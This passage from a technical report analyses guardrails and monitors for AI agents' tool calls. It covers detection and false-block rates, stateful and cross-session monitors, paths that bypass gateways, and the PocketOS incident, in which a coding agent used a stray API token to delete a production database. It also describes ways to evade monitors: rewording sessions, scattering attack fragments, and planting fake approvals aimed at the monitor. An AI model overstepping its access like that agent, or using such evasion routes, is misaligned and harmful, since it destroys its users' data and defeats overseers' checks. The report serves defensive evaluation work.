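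The results for system administration are the most relevant to the `change` tool. Agents took unsafe actions in 21.5% of these runs without a guardrail and in 16.5% with repaired plans. Task completion barely changed between conditions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 70% in the text and 34% to 38% in a chart.

Verma and colleagues found only one case in 1,600 runs where a model refused in text while making a forbidden call. They suggest that newer models, different scenarios or their stricter definition could explain the contrast with GAP. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer models can't be the whole explanation, and the scenarios and the definition probably matter more.

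### False blocks when harmful calls are rare

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than a company would see. More than a quarter of Ray's AgentDojo instructions were violations, while a payment agent might make thousands of legitimate calls for each harmful one. With the same error rates, a smaller share of the guardrail's blocks would be correct at the company than in the test.

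Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and Llama Guard 3 has the same rates on these calls as on the AgentDojo instructions. Ray didn't measure it on calls from AgentDojo. It would catch about 5 of the harmful calls (10 × 0.54) and wrongly block 999 legitimate ones (9,990 × 0.10), so about 1 block in 186 would be correct.

The false-block rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.05% for half the blocks to be correct at the same recall. RAIL Guard's lower false-positive rate helps, but not enough. If its check caught 27% of harmful calls and wrongly blocked 2.2% of legitimate ones, it would block about 220 legitimate calls for every 3 harmful ones it caught.

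These numbers are more tolerable if a block does little harm. A false alarm on a web page may only make the agent look for another source. False alarms do much more harm if each one stops a supplier's payment or adds to a reviewer's approval fatigue.

### Tests of the cloud products

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published independent test of Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields or Model Armor on agent tasks. Zhang and colleagues work at Amazon and ran their models through Bedrock, but the seven defenses they compared came from research papers and did not include Bedrock Guardrails.

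The results for open models can't fill this gap, because Llama Guard 3 classifies harmful content, while all three cloud providers also offer filters made specifically for prompt attacks. Those filters may or may not do much better on injections.

Third-party tests of the cloud products on prompts have produced very different results. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* found that Model Armor, Bedrock Guardrails and Azure Content Safety each blocked between 95% and 97% of its test prompts. A leaderboard titled *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* reports recall of 27.9% for Microsoft's Prompt Shields, 10.7% for Model Armor and 5.7% for Bedrock Guardrails. The leaderboard appears to come from GuardionAI, a competitor that ranks its own product first, so its figures deserve little trust. Still, a company that saw only one of these comparisons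 would be badly misled about what it was buying.

False-block rates vary just as much. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes harmless queries related to the EU's AI Act, sorted into 27 categories. Bedrock Guardrails wrongly flagged 28% of them on average, ranging from 0% in one category to 94% in another. Azure Content Safety wrongly flagged only 0.2%, but a classifier that flagged almost nothing would get the same result, so the figure means little without the recall.

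### What a fair test requires

A fair test would start with the company's own violations and label each call separately. It should include pairs of calls that differ only in the detail that makes one a violation, such as deleting `vol-0412` and deleting `vol-0421`. The classifier should receive exactly what it would receive in production, which might be a whole serialized call or just the word "delete", as the walk-through of AWS's sample code showed.

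The test also needs enough cases. If a guardrail catches all 59 harmful calls in a representative sample, the company can be 95% confident that the guardrail's miss rate is below 5%. Showing that the false-block rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate calls with no wrong blocks. AgentDojo's 35 injection goals were too few for Ray's method of choosing thresholds. At a target miss rate of 5%, the method chose thresholds that made all 23 judges block everything.

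Ray recommends reporting recall and the false-block rate at the threshold the company will use, since two judges with the same AUC can perform very differently at that threshold. Comparing products takes extra care because their scores use different scales. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, converted Model Armor's four levels and Azure's eight to a common scale from 0 to 1.

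The tester should then run complete tasks with the guardrail on and off, and report how many attacks succeeded, how many tasks were completed and what share of calls the guardrail blocked. Classifiers generally detect fewer attacks when attackers adapt to them, so results against a fixed set of attacks are likely to overstate how well the guardrail works.

A company can measure false blocks on its own traffic with Model Armor's "inspect only" mode or by logging the scores from AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks. With Foundry's agent guardrails, it would have to replay recorded traffic through a test agent. Recall is harder to measure with any of the three, because real traffic contains few harmful calls and nobody has labeled them.

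## Whether memory of the session would catch more

Some harm appears only across several calls. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it a few steps later and then send the summary to an outside address. Each call can look ordinary on its own. A check with a record of the earlier calls has a better chance of stopping the last one, but how much better depends on what the record contains and how the check uses it.

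### What a stateless check lacks

If *x*ₜ is the text in request number *t*, the verdict of a stateless check is:

vₜ = f(xₜ)

A stateful check also uses a record *m* of what came before, and updates that record after each request:

vₜ = f(xₜ, mₜ₋₁) and mₜ = g(xₜ, mₜ₋₁)

The record could be a full log, a summary or a single number.

A stateless service keeps nothing between requests, but it can still evaluate the session's history if the caller resends it with each request, up to the service's length limit.

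A check can lack context at four levels, and each needs a different remedy:

| Level | What the check lacks | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a call | It gets the word "delete" but not the name of the volume | The developer, by sending the whole call |
| Within a session | The agent read customer records ten calls ago and is now emailing an outsider | The harness or the gateway |
| Across sessions | Monday's session saved a false note that Thursday's session is acting on | A log or database that outlasts the session |
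| Across accounts | An attacker has given each of twenty accounts a harmless-looking part of one job | Whoever runs the service for all those accounts |

AWS's sample code has the problem within a call because it checks each value separately. Fixing that problem requires no memory of the session. Fixing the others does, and the record of the session must be tied to something an attacker can't easily replace. If it is tied to a session identifier passed as an ordinary tool argument, a manipulated agent could change the identifier and start with a clean record. Tying the record to the identity in the login token is safer.

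### Twelve payments of 900

Suppose the company lets its agent make payments of up to 1,000 each without a person's approval. A fraudster gets his account onto the supplier list and has the agent make twelve payments of 900 to it. Each payment is within the limit, but together they total 10,800.

A stateless classifier would give all twelve payments much the same score, because their text differs only in the invoice number. A running total for each payee stops most of them without a classifier. If the company allows each payee 5,000 a day, the first five payments go through, for a total of 4,500. The sixth would bring the total to 5,400, so the payment tool refuses it and the ones after it, and the company loses 4,500 instead of 10,800.

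A Cedar rule can't keep this total, but the payment tool can store it in a database and run a statement like this before each payment:

```
UPDATE payee_totals
SET paid_today = paid_today + 900
WHERE account = '8820-5516'
  AND paid_today + 900 <= 5000;
```

The tool pays only if the statement changes a row. Because the database compares and adds in one step, two simultaneous payments can't both use the same allowance.

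The choice of which payments to total matters as much as the cap. A per-session total returns to zero when the fraudster starts a new session. To get around a per-payee cap, he needs a second account on the list, so the company might also want a daily cap on everything the agent pays. A low cap stops more fraud but also delays payment to a real supplier who sends six small invoices at once. The company can work out in advance when these false blocks will happen, which it can't do with a classifier's score.

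### A gradual change of purpose

Suppose a session begins with a request to find duplicate supplier invoices. Later messages ask the agent to add the suppliers' contact details, then to include customers "for comparison", and finally to send the result to an outside consultant. Each request extends the previous one a little. A counter would not catch this, because there is no running total that passes a limit.

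A fixed rule can still help with part of this. The harness could set a flag when the session reads customer data and then block email to outside addresses. The flag is as exact as a running total. But the rule would also block a report that the company had ordered from a consultant, and it would miss a change of purpose that doesn't involve customer data. A person or system still has to judge whether the new task is part of the original one.

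### Rules with a session record

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that keeps both counters and flags. Before the agent runs anything, it submits a plan listing its tool calls, their arguments and the permissions they need. NEXUS applies nine fixed rules to the plan, searches the arguments for things such as passwords, and computes a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. Between turns, NEXUS can store which sensitive items the session has exposed, which permissions it has gathered, how many unsafe attempts it has made and how much it has cost.

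The researchers wrote 120 sessions of two to four turns. In 95 of them, one "critical" turn makes the session as a whole unsafe, and the other 25 are legitimate. Without session memory, NEXUS caught none of the critical turns. With it, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on the legitimate sessions.

In one of these sessions, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarizes it and sends the contents to an outside address. The last call is a network request that breaks no rule on its own. A monitor with memory has a record that the file was exposed, and a rule connects that record to the outgoing request. Hossain and colleagues got this result without adding a trained model, so a few stored facts can be enough to catch sequences that fit them.

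The jump from 0 to 95 is much weaker evidence about real attacks. Hossain and colleagues wrote both the monitor and the sessions, and the types of session correspond closely to the facts the monitor stores. For instance, twenty sessions consist of repeated unsafe attempts, and the monitor counts unsafe attempts. The zero also follows from the design, since no single step in these sessions contains the whole unsafe pattern. But the released dataset's description gives the per-turn check an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.5, which is impossible if the check caught nothing.

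The lack of false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions is also weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. On another set of 200 single plans, which the researchers wrote without using the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS interfered with 16 of the 35 legitimate plans. That set didn't test session memory, but it shows how the underlying rules perform on cases they don't fit. Hossain and colleagues say they still need to test the memory on records of real agents, whose sessions can include hundreds of calls.

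Even when session memory catches a transfer, the policy only asks the user to confirm it. An honest clerk may well refuse if an injected instruction caused the transfer, but an attacker who is the user will confirm it.

NEXUS also failed to distinguish harmful purposes from harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues ran it on AgentHarm, a public benchmark, using 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often need the same tools. They gave it the tools but not the users' prompts. It flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks, and its precision of 51% implies that it also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones. They therefore recommend combining it with a check that reads the prompt.

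### A model that follows the conversation

A trained model might track purpose directly. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built one for chat. It turns each user message into a list of numbers, *e*ₜ, and a recurrent neural network combines these with its state from the previous turn:

hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

The final classifier gets both the state *h*ₜ and the current message *e*ₜ, so it can react to a slow build-up or to one blatant request. The state stays the same size however long the conversation runs.

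The researchers tested DeepContext and the three cloud providers' filters on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. The last column below follows from the other two and is not in their results.

| Check | Recall | Precision | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | about 4% |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 63% | about 8% |
| AWS prompt-attack filter | 40% | 36% | about 19% |
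| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 11% | 62% | about 2% |

Missing history can't be the only reason AWS's and Microsoft's filters did poorly. Albrethsen and colleagues present these figures as a strong argument for memory, and they blame Microsoft's low recall on cloud services often judging prompts in isolation. But they also tested single-message jailbreaks, which have no history to miss. AWS's filter caught 4% of those, Microsoft's caught none and Google's caught 96%. The AWS and Microsoft filters may look for jailbreak techniques, while many of the test prompts may simply have asked for something harmful.

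There are other reasons for caution. Albrethsen and colleagues work at Highflame, the company behind DeepContext. Some test conversations came from the same collections as DeepContext's training data, though not the same samples. The tester also decides how much history a stateless service receives. The test used chat messages, so it did not measure recall for harmful tool calls.

A smaller result in the same study is more useful to a developer who is deciding how much history to resend. The researchers gave four language models either the whole conversation or only the last five turns:

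| Model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of them did better with the whole conversation. Ray showed that extra information can't make the best possible check worse, but it can make real models less accurate. A developer who resends everything may therefore pay more for a check that catches less. An attacker can also evade a fixed window by spreading the build-up over more turns than the window holds.

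### What tool calls reveal after the session

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, studied the record of tool calls instead of the chat. The main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the arguments of tool calls, their results or both. Detectors given only metadata (the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the result) had an AUC of around 0.64, not far above random guessing. With the content of the arguments and results, the AUC rose to 0.89 or more.

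The best detectors, with an AUC of 0.975, combined many decision trees and used the pooled content of all the calls in a session, ignoring their order. A neural network that used the order of the calls and the flow of data between them got 0.917. In this dataset, the content of the calls mattered more than their order. This doesn't show that order is unimportant in general, because a tampered argument can give an attack away by itself, and the attackers weren't trying to spread the harm over steps that each looked innocent.

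Testing such a detector on tasks it saw in training can inflate its score. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the AUC for metadata rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task rather than what an attack looks like. The stricter split may still overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. Eight models produced the harmless sessions, while all the attacks targeted a single model, so a detector could partly have learned that model's typical behavior.

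These detectors can classify a session only after it is complete, and Zavrak presents them as a tool for audits and investigations. In the running example, the audit would find the fraudulent payment after the money had gone. It could still help the company recover the money or prevent another such payment.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

Ending a session usually clears the model's prompt, but not the agent's saved notes, the files it wrote or the rows it changed in a database. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents CSTM-Bench, a test covering 26 types of attack that use such leftovers. In some, the requests escalate slowly from one session to the next. In others, fragments that look unrelated add up to an attack, or the agent turns sensitive data into a harmless-looking summary that is sent out in a later session.

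Each set in CSTM-Bench has 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks. A harmless lookalike might be a long run of routine approvals followed by a request for one more. Every scenario comes with a policy for the agent, such as a ban on customer-support agents revealing internal systems, so there is a definite answer to whether an attack occurred.

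Azarafrooz compared three ways of reading the sessions, all with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- A per-session judge reads each session separately and raises an alarm if any of them violates the policy.
- A full-log reader gets all the sessions at once, in order.
- A 50-item memory keeps the messages it ranks as most unusual and passes only those to the model.

To make the attacks harder to find, he then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword each session the per-session judge had flagged, until the judge passed it or six attempts had failed. The model had to keep concrete details such as file paths and tool names, so that the evidence linking the sessions remained. Azarafrooz calls this second set the cross-session set.

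| Reader | Attacks caught, original set | Attacks caught, cross-session set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The rewriting was meant to lower the per-session judge's recall, which fell by almost half. The full-log reader's recall fell just as much, which is more surprising because it had all the evidence. Length limits can't explain this, since the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window. In six of the cross-session attacks, the judge flagged at least one session, but the full-log reader raised no alarm even though its log included that same session. Azarafrooz attributes this to a few suspicious messages getting lost among many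 that look like authorized work. The full-log reader did catch five of the twelve attacks that the judge missed, so reading the full log had some value.

The 50-item memory kept most of its recall and raised the fewest false alarms, but the reason is less clear. Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, fewer than the memory's 50 slots, so discarding messages can't have helped much unless the memory stores something smaller than whole messages. Merging or reordering messages may have helped. The model also got different instructions with the memory than with the full log, which could account for part of the gain.

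The sample is also small. The memory caught 19 of 26 attacks (95% confidence interval 54% to 86%), and the full-log reader caught 13 of 26 (32% to 68%). Comparing the two on the same scenarios is somewhat more informative. The memory caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the full-log reader caught one that the memory missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests that the memory is better, but the evidence is too weak for a company to choose an architecture based on it.

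Azarafrooz warns that the figures show only the direction of the effect, that every model in the study came from one family, and that he used first-draft prompts without trying to improve them. The scenarios are synthetic. He works at Intrinsec AI, and the study also evaluated a commercial memory system of this kind, so independent replication would be useful.

False alarms matter as much as recall, because real companies produce plenty of work that resembles an attack, such as month-end approvals or a security team's own tests. Even the best reader flagged 3 of the 14 harmless lookalikes, or 21%.

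### Attacks spread over many accounts

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attackers' own software split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent or even defensive. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. This is probably the best real-world argument for stateful monitoring.

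Brown and colleagues wanted to make such connections while an attack is still under way. Comparing every new request with every earlier one would take too long, so their monitor works in stages:

1. An ordinary classifier gives the new request a score for suspiciousness.
2. The monitor converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests from any account.
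3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse.

The researchers hid attacks on practice security exercises in a stream of harmless agent and web traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor detected 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary classifier alone detected 75% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.7% of the harmless conversations.

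With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor kept its advantage, but recall fell. It detected 66% of attacks at a false-block rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the classifier alone. That rate means interrupting about 400 of the test's 27,200 harmless conversations. Attacks would make up an even smaller share of real traffic.

Detection is also less useful when it comes late, so Brown and colleagues counted how many harmful steps the attacker completed before detection. In one comparison, at a hundred to one, 99% of cases ended within about 25 harmful steps with the stateful monitor and 37 with the classifier alone. Even 25 steps would be far too many for an agent that can make irreversible payments. The measure suits long intrusions better, because they take many steps to do serious damage.

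Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that changing names and vocabulary could scatter the parts of an attack over several groups, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related groups instead of one. The monitor also unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try them tend to reuse variations of the same text from different accounts.

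A company with one payment agent can connect only its own employees' sessions. If a fraudster tries the same trick on fifty companies, only a provider that serves them all could notice the pattern. When the work is split between clouds, each provider may see only part of it.

### Delay, false alarms, storage and hostile text

How much delay memory adds depends on its form. Resending the whole history is the expensive way. If each of *n* calls adds *L* tokens and the harness resends everything each time, the guardrail has to process this many tokens in total:

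L × n(n + 1) / 2

If a guardrail rechecks the whole session history at every call, a session of 200 calls of 500 tokens each would require it to process about 10 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if it checks each call once. The history would also exceed Model Armor's 65,536-token limit after 131 calls.

Compact records avoid most of this delay. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 0.2 milliseconds per decision for NEXUS on an ordinary processor, though they measured it on single plans. DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 77 to 235 for the three cloud filters, whose figures include some network time. Brown and colleagues report that about 99% of requests take almost no longer than with an ordinary classifier, and only the rest wait for the language model's review.

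Memory can make a false alarm last longer. A wrong block by a stateless check affects one call, but a stateful monitor may treat the rest of the session more strictly because of it. In one of Hossain and colleagues' sessions, three blocked deletions put the monitor into a stricter mode, and it then required confirmation for a file read it would otherwise have allowed. If a company applied that rule to a turn of 200 legitimate calls, and errors were independent, the chance of at least three wrong blocks would be 8% at a false-block rate of 0.5% and 76% at a rate of 2%. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem when ambiguous requests stayed in their monitor's memory too long and increased its false positives. A monitor's memory therefore needs a rule for when entries expire as well as a rule for what to add.

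Storing session data also creates a security risk. A log that lets a monitor recognize stolen customer data may have to contain customer data, which makes it another target that the company must protect and eventually delete. Keeping only metadata would reduce the risk, but Zavrak's results suggest that this would also remove most of the useful signal. For known risks, the company can often store only the fact it needs, such as today's total for each payee or a flag showing that the session has read customer records. Monitoring across accounts is more sensitive because the reviewing model reads different customers' conversations together.

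A monitor with a longer memory also reads more text that an attacker may have written, and some of that text may be meant for the monitor itself. Azarafrooz included attacks in which individually harmless messages form an instruction to the monitor when read together. In others, a final message claims that everything before it was an authorized exercise. The benchmark counts a miss if the monitor withdraws its alarm because of such a claim, since the monitor cannot check whether the claim is true.

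Brown and colleagues' testers tried something similar with fake approvals and fake classifier results. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and missed it in the rest, even though its instructions were to treat everything in the transcripts as untrusted. A running total doesn't have this weakness, because nothing the fraudster writes in a payment memo changes the sum. He can still keep his payments just under the cap, and the company then loses up to that amount every day until somebody notices.

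## Which actions reach the guardrail

A running total stops the fraudster's twelve payments only if they all go through the tool that keeps the total. If the agent finds a password for the bank's own payment service and sends the request from a script, the total doesn't change and the tool can't block the payment. Classifiers and authorization rules have the same weakness, because they can't check actions that never reach them.

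Coverage is the share of an agent's action paths that pass through a given control, whether or not the control then decides correctly. It is separate from accuracy, because recall counts only the harmful actions that a check receives. If a share *c* of harmful actions reaches a check with recall *R*, the check stops this share of the total:

c × R

If, hypothetically, 60% of harmful actions reach a classifier (*c*) and it recognizes 88% of those (*R*), it stops about 53% of all harmful actions. A perfect classifier in the same place would stop only 60%. Detection rates like the ones Ray measured for Llama Guard estimate *R* but don't measure *c*.

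### Fifteen paths from decision to action

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an action and eight placements for a control, including no control. For each combination of path and placement, they worked out from the design whether the action would pass through the control.

The table gives the results for three placements. The first is a plain gateway, which receives tool calls sent over HTTP. The second is the harness's own permission checks. The third is a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs open files, start other programs and connect to the network. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the company has connected the parts.

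| Action path | Plain gateway | Harness checks | Kernel control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call to a local server through input and output pipes | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call to a local server through a socket | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Command or program that the harness starts and waits for | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that only computes something in the harness's memory | Missed | Checked | Missed |
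| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls another tool server | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call, such as reading a resource | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | Missed | Missed | Checked |
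| Request to a local helper program, which acts on it or passes it on | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or similar service | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Program that keeps running after the tool call ends | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Checked |

A plain gateway therefore checks one path unconditionally, harness checks cover five, and a kernel control could cover 13. No guardrail placed above the kernel covers any of the five paths at the bottom of the table.

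Three of the other placements also use a gateway. A company can block network connections that bypass the gateway, which prevents the actions that rely on them but doesn't evaluate those actions. The company can also route calls to local tool servers through the gateway, which then checks three paths. Harness checks cover five paths, and adding a plain gateway doesn't increase that number. A policy engine inside the harness's process covers the same five.

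The kernel control has the widest coverage but the least informative data. A gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, and the harness also has the session's context. A kernel control gets file paths, network addresses and the history of each process, mixed with the activity of unrelated programs. It could record that a program connected to the bank, but not the amount or the payee.

These counts are less exact than they look. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. They also give Claude Code's built-in file editing as an example of an operation that harness checks miss, although a harness can check its own editing tools. The *Run Modes* documentation for Cursor, another coding agent, describes a setting that checks edits to files outside the project. The analysis also marks two paths as "depends" for a plain gateway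 but as missed when harness checks are added to it. This is probably a mistake, since adding checks shouldn't reduce coverage.

The number of paths also doesn't measure the share of an agent's actions that reach the guardrail. A customer-service agent that can only call tools over HTTP may send every action through a plain gateway, while a coding agent with a terminal can use most of the 15 paths in one afternoon.

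### What the test runs confirmed

Toyoda and colleagues then tested all eight placements with a fixed set of 15 actions. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start programs, open network connections or access credentials. Together, the 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to local servers through pipes, direct operations by the harness's code, and direct network connections. The rest of the table relies on the design analysis alone.

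A script replayed the same actions through a real harness in each run, with no language model involved, so differences in the results came from the controls and not from an agent's choices. Before each run, the script attempted a forbidden action and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. A separate sensor recorded kernel activity. The researchers compared these records with the control's log and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. When the log showed a denial, they confirmed from the kernel records that the action had not happened.

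The plain gateway checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP. Blocking direct connections also stopped the two network actions. Harness checks and a gateway together covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. The gateway in that run was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a product that companies can deploy.

The kernel control, ActPlane, had almost the opposite result. It checked seven of the eight other actions and killed one of them, a program launch. But it missed all seven tool calls because it had no hooks for them (points in the kernel where the control attaches a check). It missed one network message for the same reason. A kernel control could in principle check tool calls, but only if somebody has built those checks. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

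Harness checks and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions if each had worked as it did alone. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they didn't test this combination.

They also sorted existing products by placement and found that gateways were the largest group. They put Microsoft Foundry and Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, with the plain gateways, but relied on documentation and didn't run either. Their list omits AWS's and Google's agent gateways. They classify proxies that handle only model traffic as no control, which seems too strict because Google's semantic governance, for example, can remove a tool call from the model's response before the harness receives it.

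"Checked" in this study means only that the action passed through a control. A badly written rule or a weak classifier could still have allowed it.

### Five ways to delete one volume

With a rule in AgentCore Policy, the company can stop the `change` tool from deleting the production volume `vol-0421` without approval. But if the agent can also run commands in a terminal, it has ways to delete the same volume that don't go through the gateway:

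| How the agent deletes `vol-0421` | What a plain gateway receives | What a harness check receives |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `change` on a remote server | The tool's name and arguments | The tool's name and arguments |
| Calls `change` on a server on its own machine | Nothing | The tool's name and arguments |
| Runs a command that sends the request to the cloud provider | Nothing | The whole command |
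| Runs a script that sends the request | Nothing | Possibly only the script's name |
| Schedules the script to run at midnight | Nothing | The scheduling command, but not the deletion |

The command in the third row uses two of the paths in the study. The harness can check the command before running it, but not the network connection that the command then opens. Checking the command is enough if it contains the whole request, but for `python cleanup.py` the check also has to read the file.

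A kernel control could detect the connection to the cloud provider, but not whether the request deletes `vol-0421`, deletes the leftover test volume or only lists the volumes. It is better suited to a blunt rule, such as one that blocks every program the agent starts from connecting to the cloud provider.

An agent with only the company's three tools has no terminal, so it can't use the last three methods. If somebody gives it a terminal to save time, coverage may fall sharply even though every existing guardrail still works.

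### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, the agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used the third method on a real company, PocketOS. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, and it kept its data with the hosting provider Railway.

The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier to Railway's API using `curl`, a program that makes web requests from a terminal. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups on the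 same volume were gone.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes and wouldn't have stored it if he had. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the main facts to ABC News. Cooper said that the token had full permissions and that the agent had called an old endpoint without Railway's usual delay on deletions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway restored the data from its own disaster backups.

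The two companies disagree about who was responsible for how much the token could do. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

The controls around the agent failed in different ways:

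- **Written instructions.** Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were only text in the prompt. One rule prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane makes much of a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model writes such an explanation when somebody asks for one, and it isn't a record of how the agent reached its decision.
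- **Cursor's sandbox.** A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can use. Cursor's *Terminal*, documentation from the month after the incident, describes a default sandbox that blocks network access except to listed addresses, and Railway's API is not among them. The request got through, so PocketOS may have switched off or loosened the sandbox, or the sandbox may have failed. Somebody could also have approved the command, although Crane describes the agent as acting on its own. Neither he nor Railway says which settings PocketOS used.
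- **Railway's permission check.** This check did receive the request, and it correctly found that the token allowed the deletion. The coverage was complete, but the permission was far too broad.
- **Railway's undo period.** Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API didn't. The same action was reversible by one path and immediate by another.

A gateway for MCP tool calls would not have received the request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway's API. A check in the harness could have read the whole command. The word `volumeDelete` is an obvious warning, but an identifier like `vol-0421` doesn't show what the volume holds. By its own later account, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A classifier that was also given the task might have detected that nobody had asked for a deletion, and a rule requiring a person's approval for every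 `volumeDelete` would have stopped the command without interpreting it.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

### Closing the other paths

The simplest way to raise coverage is to remove paths that the agent doesn't need. If an agent can reach the network only through the gateway, a `curl` command to anywhere else fails. In tests by Toyoda and colleagues, this kind of block stopped both direct network actions. Coding agents need some access, for example to download software packages, so their makers offer intermediate settings. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels for AWS's coding agent, from the minimum it needs to run up to the open internet. Customers can also write their own access list.

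A list of permitted addresses can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones sent to the same address. Cursor's default list includes Google's API addresses because many development tools use them, but those APIs can also be used to delete Google Cloud disks. An agent that found a suitable Google credential could probably carry out a deletion like the one at PocketOS from inside the default sandbox.

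Credentials therefore matter at least as much as the network. The company can keep the cloud credential on the server that runs `change`, so that the agent can call the tool but never has the token. The cloud provider would then refuse a stray `curl` command because it would lack a valid token. If the agent must have a token, the company can give it one that can't delete production volumes, and the cloud provider enforces that limit on all five methods in the table. Toyoda and colleagues' placements are all on the agent's side, but the service at the other end receives the request whichever path it takes, so that service is the best place for a rule about the most damaging actions.

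Hiding stored tokens also helps. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a mode in which the agent has to ask before reading files outside the project folder. By default, the agent can still read those files without asking. The new mode doesn't protect a token saved inside the project, and Crane doesn't say where the file with his token was.

Some protections work even if the company has overlooked a path an agent can take. Railway now also delays API deletions by 48 hours, so a customer can undo them however the agent sent them. Crane wants providers to also require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as one sent by text message.

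Even with narrow credentials, it makes sense to combine placements, because each gets information that the others lack. *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for Zed, a code editor with its own agent, explains that permissions for individual tools are of limited use when the agent runs a complicated script. Zed therefore adds restrictions that the operating system enforces. The tool permission can stop a call because of its arguments, and the sandbox can stop anything the script tries to do outside the sandbox's limits.

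Cursor made a similar combination its recommended default on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the PocketOS deletion. Commands on the user's trusted list run immediately. Others run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews those that need more access. A repeat of the PocketOS command would therefore probably reach the classifier. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow a call that the user would have blocked. A user can choose "Run Everything", which turns off both the sandbox and the classifier, and a user who puts `curl` on the trusted list bypasses both for every `curl` command.

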